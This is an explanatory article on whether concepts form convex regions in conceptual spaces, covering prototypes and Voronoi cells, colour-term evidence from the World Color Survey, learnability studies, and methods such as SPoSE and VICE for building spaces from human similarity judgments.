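# Concept regions in neural networks and human similarity judgments

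## What does it mean to say that a concept is a region in a space?

A concept lets a person treat different things, such as two different apples, as things of one kind. In the theory of conceptual spaces, which the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has developed since 1990, each thing a person can perceive or think about is a point in a space. Similar things lie close together, and a concept is a region of that space. Gärdenfors also claims that the regions of natural human concepts are convex, which means roughly that they have no dents, holes or gaps.

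Artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognisers and chatbots, also turn their inputs into points in a space. Researchers have therefore asked whether concepts inside a network occupy regions of the shape Gärdenfors proposed, and whether a network arranges concepts by similarity as people do.

### How an input becomes a point

A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, as Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021) explain in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer with two units receives the numbers 2 and 1. The first unit has the weights 1 and 1, so its weighted sum is 3. The second has the weights 0.5 and −3, so its weighted sum is −2. If the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, as is common, the layer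 outputs the list (3, 0), which becomes the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a task.

The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input there, also called an embedding. Such a list is a vector, and its numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point in a plane, and 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic applies. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) studies an image model with 12 layers of that size. The space of all possible vectors at a layer is called its representation space, and one photograph becomes a different point in each layer's space.

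Once inputs are represented as points, we can measure the distances between them. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. If a pear is at (3, 0), a quince at (3, 1) and a lorry at (9, 8), the pear is 1 away from the quince and 10 away from the lorry. We can read the short distance as a sign that the network treats the pear and the quince as similar, but a person might not agree. The coordinates also have no labels. Gärdenfors, in *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, accepted that one can describe a network's activity as a space with dimensions, but pointed out that there is no general recipe for finding out what those dimensions mean.

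### Dimensions, domains and the concept of an apple

The axes of a conceptual space, which Gärdenfors calls quality dimensions, are the respects in which people judge things to be alike or different, such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. Each dimension has its own structure. Weight is a line that starts at zero and runs one way. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors describes colour as having three dimensions. Hue is a circle that leads from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, saturation runs from grey to full intensity, and brightness runs from white to black.

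Psychologists call dimensions integral when something cannot have a value on one without having a value on the other. For example, a sound cannot have a pitch without having a loudness. They can test for this by asking people to sort objects quickly on one dimension while another varies. If the irrelevant variation slows people down, the two dimensions are integral. If people can ignore it, as they can ignore hue when sorting by size, the dimensions are separable. Gardenfors and Lohndorf (2013), in *What is a domain?*, define a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour, taste and shape are examples of domains.

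The theory distinguishes properties from concepts. A property, such as red, round or sweet, is a convex region in a single domain. Hernández-Conde notes in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that properties typically supply the meanings of adjectives. A concept, such as apple, usually spans several domains. It consists of a region in each domain (red in colour, round in shape, sweet in taste), information about how the regions correlate, and salience weights for how much each domain matters.

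The weights change with the situation. Gardenfors and Lohndorf give the example of an apple, whose taste is salient when someone eats it and whose shape is salient when an infant uses it as a ball. Suppose an apple and a tomato differ by 1 unit in colour, 1 in shape and 6 in taste, and that the distance between them is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by its weight. For eating, with a weight of 1 for taste and 0.2 for colour and shape, the distance is 6.4. For use as a ball, with a weight of 1 for shape and 0.1 for colour and taste, the distance is 1.7, so the two fruits count as much more similar.

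### Convex sets

A set of points is convex if, for any two of its points, it also contains every point on the straight line between them. In symbols, if x and y belong to the set, then so does

t x + (1 − t) y

for every number t from 0 to 1. At t = 1 the formula gives x, at t = 0 it gives y, and at t = ½ it gives the midpoint. A disc is convex. A crescent is not, since the line between its tips runs through empty space.

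The intersection of convex sets, which contains the points they all share, is always convex. If two points lie in the intersection, they both lie in every one of the sets, so the whole line between them does too. The union, which contains every point in at least one of the sets, may not be convex. Red and green may each be convex regions of colour space, but "red or green" is not, because yellow lies between them. Tětková and colleagues observe that, in logical terms, "and" preserves convexity but "or" need not.

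Stretching, rotating, shearing or shifting a space keeps straight lines straight, so convex sets stay convex. This matters for neural networks because their layers can carry the same information in coordinates that differ by such a change.

Gärdenfors predicts that apple shapes form a convex region in a space where each point is a whole shape. This means that if two shapes are both apple shapes, so is every shape between them. Hernández-Conde took the dimple at an apple's stalk as evidence against the theory, because it makes the fruit itself non-convex. Gärdenfors replied that his prediction is about the space of shapes, not the fruit. He also conceded that nobody can test the prediction directly until someone specifies how that space is laid out. This is a large concession, because whether a shape counts as "between" two others depends on the coordinates, and a region that is convex in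 one coordinate system may not be convex in another.

A convex region can have fuzzy edges. In *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) give each point a degree of membership from 0 to 1. They impose a condition that ensures membership along the line between two points never drops below the lower of the values at the two ends. The points with membership above any chosen degree then form a convex set.

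### Prototypes and the cells around them

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators showed that people judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a desk chair to be a better example of a chair than a beanbag. Psychologists call how good an example something is its typicality, and they call the most typical example the prototype. A definition that sorts things into members and non-members does not explain these differences. If a concept is a region in a space, we would expect them, because some points in a region are more central than others.

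Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, adds that the prototype need not be anything that exists. It is a position in the space, often with no value on some dimensions. For example, the prototypical bird has a general shape but presumably no particular age.

Prototypes also lead to convex regions. Suppose each concept has one prototype in the space, and every other point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. The points nearest a given prototype form its Voronoi cell, and with Euclidean distance every such cell is convex.

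Let p and q be two prototypes. A point x is at least as close to p as to q when

‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖²

where the double bars stand for length. (Squaring both distances does not change which is smaller.) Multiplying out gives

‖x‖² − 2 p·x + ‖p‖² ≤ ‖x‖² − 2 q·x + ‖q‖²

where p·x means that one multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is

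2 (q − p)·x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

which contains x only in its first power. The boundary is therefore flat: a straight line in the plane, a plane in ordinary space. Everything on one side of a flat boundary is a half-space, and half-spaces are convex, since if two points satisfy an inequality of this kind, any weighted average of them does too. The cell of p is the set of points that satisfy one such inequality for every rival prototype. It is an intersection of half-spaces, and so it is convex.

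Suppose a plane has three prototypes, A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (2, 4), and let u be a point's horizontal coordinate and v its vertical one. By the last inequality, a point is at least as close to A as to B when 12u ≤ 36, or u ≤ 3. It is at least as close to A as to C when 4u + 8v ≤ 20, or u + 2v ≤ 5, and at least as close to B as to C when u − v ≥ 2. These conditions give the following cells.

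| Prototype | Points in its cell |
|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | u ≤ 3 and u + 2v ≤ 5 |
| B (6, 0) | u ≥ 3 and u − v ≥ 2 |
| C (2, 4) | u + 2v ≥ 5 and u − v ≤ 2 |

The three boundaries meet at (3, 1), which is equally far from all three prototypes. The example also shows that the union of two regions may not be convex. The point (0, 2) belongs to A and the point (7, 4) to B, but their midpoint, (3.5, 3), belongs to C. A concept with both A and B as prototypes would therefore not be convex here. "Chair" might need two prototypes in this way, one for desk chairs and another for beanbags.

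The proof needs the squares to cancel, and with other measures of distance they may not. Manhattan distance adds up the differences along each axis, like the route of a taxi through a grid of streets. If the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (12, 4), the point (7, 0) is 7 from the first and 9 from the second, and the point (3, 8) is 11 from the first and 13 from the second. Both points are nearer to the first prototype, but their midpoint, (5, 4), is nearer to the second, at a distance of 7 rather than 9. In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams acknowledge that cells under Manhattan distance need not be convex. They show that the cells are still star-shaped, a weaker property which means that every point between the prototype and a member belongs to the concept, though points between two members may not.

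This exception affects the core of the theory. According to Bechberger and Kühnberger, researchers in this tradition measure distance within a domain with the Euclidean formula but combine domains with the Manhattan one. The proof therefore covers red and sweet, which each belong to a single domain, but not apple, which combines several. For this reason, *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) drops the convexity requirement and models concepts as star-shaped regions with graded membership.

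### Why expect convex concepts at all?

Gärdenfors came to convexity through the problem of induction, specifically the question of why people extend some patterns to new cases and not others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but people expect emeralds first examined after it to be green, not grue. Gärdenfors's explanation is that green is a convex region of the ordinary colour space and grue is not. He regards convexity as necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient.

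If a concept is convex, a learner can generalise by interpolation. Someone who has learned that a pale crimson and a deep scarlet are both red can conclude that every shade between them is red, without having seen those shades. But this inference is reliable only if the categories that matter to the learner are convex in the dimensions the learner uses.

Convex concepts should also be easy to learn when each is represented by a prototype. A learner can average a few examples of a concept to get its prototype, then assign every other case to the concept with the nearest prototype. In the plane above, six numbers are enough to categorize infinitely many points. A new example moves one prototype a little and changes only that concept's boundaries. This efficiency comes from the prototypes, and convexity is a by-product. A learner who stored irregular convex regions instead would have to store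 much more information.

The remaining reason concerns communication. In a game that the linguist Gerhard Jäger and the philosopher Robert van Rooij analysed in 2007, a sender sees a point in a colour space and sends one of a few words, and a receiver chooses a point in response. Both score higher the closer that point is to the original. If the receiver answers each word with a fixed point, the sender does best to choose the word whose point is nearest to the colour in view, and the words then divide the space into Voronoi cells. Jäger and van Rooij proved that a stable pair of strategies of this kind exists. Many different divisions can be stable, so the result explains why a community's words would have convex meanings but not which convex meanings they would have. It also assumes that both players share one space and that smaller errors are better than larger ones.

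These are arguments that convex concepts would be useful to a creature that learns and talks. Experiments are needed to find out whether people have them. A network's concepts also may or may not be convex. Tětková and colleagues point out that a network with enough layers can approximate a region of any shape, including one in several disconnected pieces.

### Shape, centre and distance

Calling a network's concepts "human-like" may mean that each concept's region is convex, that a prototype sits at the region's centre, or that the distances between concepts match the similarities people report. Researchers measure the shape of regions with convexity scores and assess the distances by correlating the model's similarities with human ones. A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another.

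A region can be convex and have no centre. "Hot" covers every temperature above some point, so it has no middle temperature. A region can also surround a prototype without being convex. A five-pointed star has a centre, but a straight line between two neighbouring tips passes outside it.

Distances between concepts can change while their regions stay convex. For example, a layer of a network could easily stretch the vertical axis to twice its length. The cells of A, B and C would all remain convex, and if later layers compensated for the stretch, the network would sort every input exactly as before. Before the stretch, A and C are the closest pair, 4.5 apart. The stretch moves C to (2, 8), more than 8 away from both A and B, which are still 6 apart and are now the closest pair. Only the first arrangement matches the judgments of people who find A and C the most alike.

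The stretch also moves some inputs closer to another region's prototype than to their own region's. An input at (0, 2.4) was in A's region and nearer to A's prototype than to C's. It moves to (0, 4.8), where the network still classifies it as A, although it is now 4.8 from A's prototype and only 3.8 from C's.

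## Do human concepts form convex regions?

In Rosch's typicality studies of the 1970s, students rated how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor), and they largely agreed with one another. People were also quicker to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was typical. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis then explained typicality, in Hernández-Conde's summary, by saying that typical members share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with members of other categories.

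These findings fit a region with a prototype at its centre, where typicality declines with distance. But they do not show that the region is convex, because a star-shaped region would produce the same ratings. Hernández-Conde proves that sorting things by their nearest prototype gives star-shaped regions under Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance and everything in between. Suppose an object O is closer to its prototype P than to any rival prototype Q, and let A be a point on the line from O to P. If d stands for distance, his argument comes to this:

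d(A, P) = d(O, P) − d(O, A) ≤ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) ≤ d(A, Q)

The equality holds because A is on the straight line from O to P. The first inequality holds because P is the prototype nearest to O, and the second because going from O to Q by way of A is never shorter than going directly. So A belongs to P's concept too. This does not establish that points between two ordinary members also belong to the concept, as convexity requires.

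### Colour names in 110 languages

Colour allows a more direct test because it has a standard space, CIELab. Its three axes run from black to white, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that the Euclidean distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

The colour names come from the World Color Survey, which the linguist Paul Kay and his co-workers launched in 1976 after critics attacked the methods of an earlier study. In that study, Kay and Brent Berlin had interviewed speakers of 20 languages living around San Francisco Bay. The new survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each, according to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*. According to *Towards More Realistic Modeling of Linguistic Color Categorization* (Correia and Ocelák, 2019), fieldworkers showed each speaker 330 coloured chips one at a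 time, in a fixed random order, and asked for a short name for each. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, and the other 10 ran from white through grey to black.

In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, Jäger (2010) used the survey to test Gärdenfors's claim. His talk *The semantics of color terms* (2010) gives the steps and figures. Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so he first looked for patterns that recur across speakers. He made a table with a row for each colour term and a column for each chip, then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with a few new ones that keep most of the variation. Fifteen components accounted for 91.6% of the variation. He used these to reconstruct a smoothed version of each speaker's categories. This step did not use the chips' positions in CIELab, so it could not simply build convexity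 into the categories.

Jäger then measured how well convex regions could reproduce the smoothed categories. For every pair of terms in a vocabulary, an algorithm found the flat boundary in CIELab that best separated the two terms' chips. In a vocabulary of six terms, each term has five such boundaries. The points on its side of all five form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex, like a Voronoi cell. On average, these regions gave 93.7% of the 330 chips, or about 309, the right term.

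Speakers differed much more in which regions they named. When Jäger looked at how they grouped six primary colours, the most common grouping, at 41.9%, had one word for green and blue and separate words for white, red, yellow and black. Another 25.2% had a word for each of the six. *Colors, features and power laws* reports a smooth transition from probable to improbable naming systems, with no clear line between possible and impossible ones. This is roughly what we would expect from Jäger and van Rooij's signalling game, in which many different divisions of the space are stable but all are convex.

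The 93.7% figure is less direct evidence of convexity than it appears. Nearly all the chips lie on the surface of the colour solid, because each has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. A straight line between two red chips therefore runs through duller colours that speakers were not asked to name. Jäger showed that flat boundaries separate the surface colours well, but not that people would call everything inside the boundaries "red". His smoothing may also have removed real departures from convexity in individual speakers' categories along with the noise.

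Some critics suspect that colour terms look alike across the survey partly because of the influence of Western colonial languages. Correia and Ocelák dropped 29 of the 110 languages from their own analysis, 26 of them because of loanwords or other signs of outside influence. Borrowing would mean that the survey provides fewer than 110 independent tests, though it would not explain why the lending languages had convex terms.

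There is much less evidence for concepts other than colours. In 2016 the philosopher Igor Douven built a space of vessel shapes and asked people which vessels were bowls and which were vases. For each participant, he took the smallest convex region containing every vessel they had called a bowl, and checked whether it also contained vessels they had not called bowls. He did the same for vases. The individual classifications passed this test with only a few exceptions, and so did the majority's classification. This result matters because "bowl" and "vase" name objects, whereas "red" names a property.

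### Are convex vocabularies easier to learn?

Colour terms might be convex because convex terms are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, review a series of experiments on this idea, including one on colour that they published in 2020. They generated many artificial colour vocabularies, each of which divided CIELab into seven categories, and measured how convex each category was. The measure uses the convex hull of a region, which is the smallest convex region that contains it:

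degree of convexity = size of the region / size of its convex hull

A convex region is its own hull, so it scores 1. A regular five-pointed star fills about 47% of its hull, the pentagon that joins its tips, so it scores about 0.47. A vocabulary's score is a weighted average over its seven categories.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained small neural networks to sort colours into the categories of different colour vocabularies. After a fixed amount of training, they tested the networks on colours they had not seen. The more convex the vocabulary, the more accurate the networks were. Convexity explained the differences in accuracy better than other simple geometric properties, and it still had an effect when the researchers controlled for whether flat boundaries could separate the categories.

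They used networks rather than people because an adult already knows a language full of convex terms and may expect a new word to be like the old ones, whereas a network trained from scratch has no earlier vocabulary. However, these networks received each colour as a point in CIELab, where colours that look alike to people are close together. The results therefore apply to learners that start with something like the human colour space. A learner whose inputs are arranged differently might easily learn other vocabularies.

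In 2025 Douven extended the method to vocabularies that are all convex. He found that natural colour vocabularies have features beyond convexity that distinguish them from artificial ones, and that these features are also associated with differences in learning.

Experiments with people and animals have mostly tested concepts of quantity. "Between 3 and 6" is convex, because any number between two numbers that qualify also qualifies. "An even number" is not convex, because 2 and 4 qualify but 3 does not. In experiments that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review, both adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones. In a larger study from 2026, adults learned invented words for such quantities. They learned the word for "at least 3", which is convex but has only one boundary, better than the words for "between 3 and 6" and "an even number". They showed an advantage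 for "between 3 and 6" over "an even number" only when the researchers controlled for differences in learning strategies. The preference for convex meanings appears in people as well as in networks, but for quantities it seems fragile.

### Prototypes without convexity

The proof that Voronoi cells are convex assumes that all prototypes have equal weight. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2017), Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes. If this person meets an unusual fox that looks a little like a dog, "dog" may come to mind more easily than "fox". To represent this, he suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight such as 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples from which the person learned the concept. The weight is 2 for a concept learned from one example and close to 1 for a concept learned from hundreds.

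Suppose the fox prototype, A, is at 0 on a line and the dog prototype, B, is at 3. The person has seen one fox and so many dogs that the weight for dogs is practically 1. Only the ratio of the weights affects the boundaries, so instead of doubling the distances to A, we can leave them alone and divide the distances to B by 2. A point x then belongs to A when

|x| ≤ |x − 3| / 2

A's region runs from x = −3 to x = 1. Every other point belongs to B, so B's region is in two pieces, one on each side of A's.

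| Point | Distance to A | Distance to B, divided by 2 | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 4 | B |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | B |

The point −1 is halfway between −5 and 3, so B's region is not convex, or even star-shaped. If the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (3, 0) in a plane, A's region is a disc of radius 2 around (−1, 0), and B's region is everything outside it. In both cases A's region is convex, although A's prototype is not at its centre.

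Gärdenfors replied in 2019 with *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*. He accepts the geometry but knows of no psychological data that support this rule for sorting things into categories. Strangely, the rule counts an animal at −5 as a dog, even though it differs from a typical dog in the same direction as a fox does, and by more.

A person can also favour a familiar concept without making any region non-convex. This happens if we subtract a constant from the squared distance to B instead of dividing the distance. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2025) study such divisions, called power diagrams, in *The Extreme Points of Fusions*. All of their cells are convex, because the squares of x cancel as in the proof for Voronoi cells, and the constant only shifts the boundary. If we subtract 3, the boundary is at x = 1, with A's region to the left and B's to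 the right. If we subtract 12, the boundary moves to x = −0.5. The regions are still convex, but A's prototype, at 0, now lies in B's region.

Exemplar models, which psychologists have developed since the 1970s, do not use prototypes. In these models, a person remembers many individual cases of each category and compares a new item with all of them. In Robert Nosofsky's 1986 version, similarity decreases with distance, and the person is most likely to choose the category with the greatest total similarity to the item.

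For example, suppose someone remembers three items as points on a line: a desk chair at 0, a footstool at 3 and a beanbag chair at 6. Suppose also that similarity halves with every unit of distance. A new item at 3 has a similarity of 1/8 to each chair, or 1/4 in total, and 1 to the footstool, so it is classed as a footstool. A new item at 0 has a total similarity of about 1.02 to the chairs and 1/8 to the footstool, so it is classed as a chair. The same is true at 6. "Chair" therefore covers both ends of the line but not the middle.

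Exemplar models allow such categories without requiring them. If a person remembers just one case of each category, the most likely category is always that of the nearest case, so the regions are ordinary Voronoi cells.

### The choice of distance and dimensions

Euclidean and Manhattan distance belong to a family of measures named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. To find the distance between two points x and y, one raises the difference on each dimension to some power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

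d(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − y₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is Manhattan distance, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean. Gärdenfors associates Euclidean distance with integral dimensions, such as those of colour. But Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment in which the best value of p for integral dimensions was 1.7, and plots an example of a non-convex cell at that value. Boundaries get straighter as p approaches 2, so these departures from convexity may be too small to notice in a survey with 330 chips. Gärdenfors replies that it is an empirical question whether concepts in a non-Euclidean space are non-convex.

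The choice of distance also affects the argument from communication. According to Hernández-Conde, Jäger's *The evolution of convex categories* (2007) cannot count as evidence for convexity because it assumes Euclidean distance. Its result does explain how categories could become convex in a space that is already Euclidean.

We can call a point "between" two others if going through it does not lengthen the trip from one to the other. With Manhattan distance, this includes every point in the rectangle that has the two others at opposite corners, not just those on the straight line joining them. By this definition, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are convex.

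Bechberger and Kühnberger illustrate the problem by treating the concept of a child as a region in a space of age and height. If the region contains a 2-year-old who is 85 centimetres tall and a 12-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall, it must also contain a 2-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall to be convex in this sense. A box cannot represent the fact that older children are usually taller, but the star-shaped regions in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* can. However, if "between" has its ordinary meaning of "on the straight line", a slanted band of ages and heights is convex and also represents the correlation. The objection therefore depends on which definition of convexity is used for separable dimensions.

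The dimensions themselves also matter. Suppose a rectangular field counts as small if its area is at most 12. In a space whose axes are length and width, fields of 1 by 12 and 12 by 1 are both small, but halfway between them is a field of 6.5 by 6.5, with an area of 42.25. "Small field" is not convex in this space. If the axes are the logarithms of length and width instead, the condition becomes

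log length + log width ≤ log 12

This describes a half-space, so the same concept is now convex. Someone who chooses the axes after seeing the concept could often make it convex. A fair test needs a space that researchers built for other reasons, as they did for colour, or derived from people's similarity judgments, if those judgments fit a geometric space at all.

### Which concepts does the claim cover?

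Hernández-Conde objects to requiring every concept to be convex. Gärdenfors answers that he regards convexity as a prediction that could turn out to be false, and never meant it as a requirement. He says it gives the theory most of its empirical content. This is a fair answer to arguments that a concept might be non-convex. But the prediction also needs a clear scope, and Gärdenfors has stated it in several forms.

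The narrowest form of the convexity claim covers only properties that belong to a single domain, such as red, sweet or heavy. This form has the best evidence, although most of it concerns colour. Some of these properties, such as "heavy" and "hot", have no prototype.

A wider form of the claim holds that an object concept such as "apple" or "bowl" has a convex region in each domain that matters to it. Douven's experiment with vessels supports this for shape. Hernández-Conde offers the swan as a counterexample. Swans are black or white but not grey, so their colours seem to form two separate regions. Gärdenfors replies that colour is not part of what makes something a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan, they would call it a swan, just as Europeans did when they first saw black swans in Australia. On this view, the concept excludes no colour, so its colour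 region is the whole of colour space, which is convex. This is plausible for swans, but without an independent way to decide which domains matter to a concept, one could set aside any domain that produced a counterexample in the same way.

The strongest version of the convexity claim holds that the concept of an object is also convex in the combined space of all its domains. This does not follow from convexity in each domain, because it also depends on how the domains vary together. Gärdenfors suggests, for example, that "mountain" is roughly a triangle in a space of width and height, because a very high formation is a mountain whatever its width, but a low, wide one may not be. Hernández-Conde points out that one side of this triangle could curve inwards, which would make the region non-convex, and nobody has given a general reason to rule this out.

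Every version of the claim is about natural concepts, which people learn easily and can use to generalise from one case to another. It does not cover "grue", "red or green", or categories made up for the occasion, such as things to rescue from a burning house.

Convexity alone does not make a concept natural. Black lies at one end of the colour solid, so the region of everything that is not black may be as convex as the region of red, but "not black" tells a listener very little. In 2020 Douven and Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts belong to a well-designed system, whose concepts are informative and easy to remember, learn and tell apart. Things under one concept should be as similar as possible to one another and as different as possible from things under the others. "Dog" meets both criteria fairly well, but "animal" covers things that are too different from one another, and "dachshund"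 covers things too similar to those under "collie". Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, question whether such criteria capture naturalness or only economy of thought.

For objects, the shape of a concept's region also depends largely on which features occur together in the world. An animal shaped like a dog probably barks rather than meows. "Dog" is useful because it picks out a dense cluster of real animals, with few or none just outside it. Such a cluster is convex when its density falls evenly from a single peak, but it can also be curved like a banana, which makes it non-convex.

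## How is human similarity measured, and does it fit a geometric space?

Jäger tested whether colour concepts are convex in CIELab, a colour space that colour scientists had already built. No such space exists for objects like dogs, canoes and wine glasses, so researchers have to start from people's judgments of how alike the objects are and find an arrangement of points that would produce those judgments.

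### Asking people what is similar

The most direct method is to show people two items at a time and ask them to rate their similarity. Each pair gets its own number, so the ratings can have any structure, including one that no geometric space could reproduce. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) point out in *Inverse MDS* that the number of pairs grows quickly. A set of n items has (n² − n)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. A person's sense of what counts as a 3 or a 6 may also drift over a long session, because the earlier pairs are no longer in view.

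Arranging pictures on a screen is faster than rating each pair separately. A person drags the pictures around so that similar ones end up close together, and each placement sets a picture's distance to every other picture already there. But a screen has only two dimensions, and four points on a flat surface can't all be the same distance apart. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore ask each person for many arrangements. The first contains every picture. In later ones, the person takes a group of pictures that ended up crowded together and spreads them over the whole screen. A program then combines the relative distances from all the arrangements into one table of dissimilarities, which may need more than two dimensions to represent.

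In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. They don't use a rating scale, so it doesn't matter if some people tend to give higher ratings than others. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third object is a table but not when it is wine. To get a single similarity for tomato and milk, researchers have to average over many third objects.

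In other tasks, people compare the other items with a query item and choose the one, two or three most like it. The odd-one-out task has no query, so it cannot show whether A is as similar to B as B is to A.

These methods do not all measure the same thing. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, with 100 online participants for each. For photographs of natural objects, tasks that measured response times mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks, such as odd-one-out, captured both. The differences were smaller for abstract shapes. Two spaces built from different tasks may therefore arrange the same objects differently without either being wrong.

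### Two large collections of judgments

The largest set of odd-one-out responses covers 1,854 objects from a database called THINGS. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, who saw photographs without labels. The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200 of them, usually once each. The data are still useful because each object appears in about 7,600 responses, alongside many different objects.

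For *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) collected similarity judgments for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train and test image recognisers. Participants saw a query photograph surrounded by eight others, and chose the most similar and the second most similar. Each answer gives 13 comparisons, because the first choice is judged more similar to the query than the seven other photographs, and the second choice more similar than the remaining six. In total, 5,572 people completed 384,277 trials.

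Roads and Love used the judgments they already had to choose informative grids, mostly from photographs likely to resemble the query. A random grid would often have contained nothing like the query, and people would have answered more or less arbitrarily. They still did not have enough judgments to fix the positions of all 50,000 photographs. When they fitted two spaces to the same data, the similarities in one correlated at only 0.62 with those in the other. For a subset of 1,000 photographs, the correlation was 0.81.

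### From judgments to a space

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. It starts by placing the items at arbitrary positions in a space with a chosen number of dimensions. It then moves the points little by little to reduce a measure of misfit, such as

Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)²

where δᵢⱼ is the judged dissimilarity of items i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points, and the sum runs over all pairs. For example, let the dissimilarity of A and B be 3, that of B and C be 4, and that of A and C be 5. No line can hold these three items, because A and C would have to be either 7 or 1 apart. A plane can, with A at (0, 3), B at (0, 0) and C at (4, 0).

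Researchers often trust only the order of the dissimilarities, so they look for a map in which more dissimilar pairs are farther apart, whatever the exact distances. Maps with different shapes can preserve the same order. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2. If we replace each distance with its square root, we get 1, 1 and 1.41, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle. The order is the same, but the middle point no longer lies on the line between the other two.

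Such a change would affect any test of convexity, because a convex region that contains the two end points must contain the middle point in the first map but need not in the second. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) warn in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that such changes can alter a map's curvature and number of dimensions without changing any judgment of which item is closer. Researchers usually prefer the map with the fewest dimensions, here the line, because it is simpler, but the judgments alone do not require that choice.

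The axes of such a map also have no particular meaning, since rotating the map leaves all the distances as they were. Zheng and colleagues designed a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) to produce axes that people can interpret. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and defines the similarity of objects i and j as the dot product of their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

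Two objects are similar if they both have high values on the same dimensions. In a triplet, the probability that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair, and so leaves k as the odd one out, is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

An algorithm adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, subject to a penalty that grows with the sum of the numbers. The penalty makes the lists sparse, meaning most values are close to zero. Rotating the axes would usually make some values negative or replace the zeros with other values. Zheng and colleagues fitted their version to 1.45 million responses. It kept 49 of the initial 90 dimensions, and the median object had non-zero values on 14 of those 49. Many dimensions have a recognisable meaning, such as being an animal, being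 food or being made of metal.

To test the method, they collected judgments for every possible triplet of 48 objects, then refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects. Its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with those measured from the new judgments, so the space generalizes beyond the comparisons used to fit it.

A dot product is not a distance. An object at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 to itself but 3 to an object at (3, 0). Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and got slightly worse predictions. This does not undermine the argument from prototypes to convexity. If a point x belongs to the concept whose prototype has the highest dot product with it, then it belongs to p rather than q when

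(p − q)·x ≥ 0

This is a half-space, so each concept is again an intersection of half-spaces, and convex.

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) refined the method by estimating how uncertain each object's value on each dimension is. It assumes that a value comes either from a narrow distribution around zero, when the dimension hardly applies to the object, or from a wide one. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values confidently above zero. On the same responses, VICE and SPoSE were about equally accurate, at 63.8% and 63.7%, but VICE needed an average of 44 dimensions and SPoSE 52. With only 5% of the data, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE still did much better.

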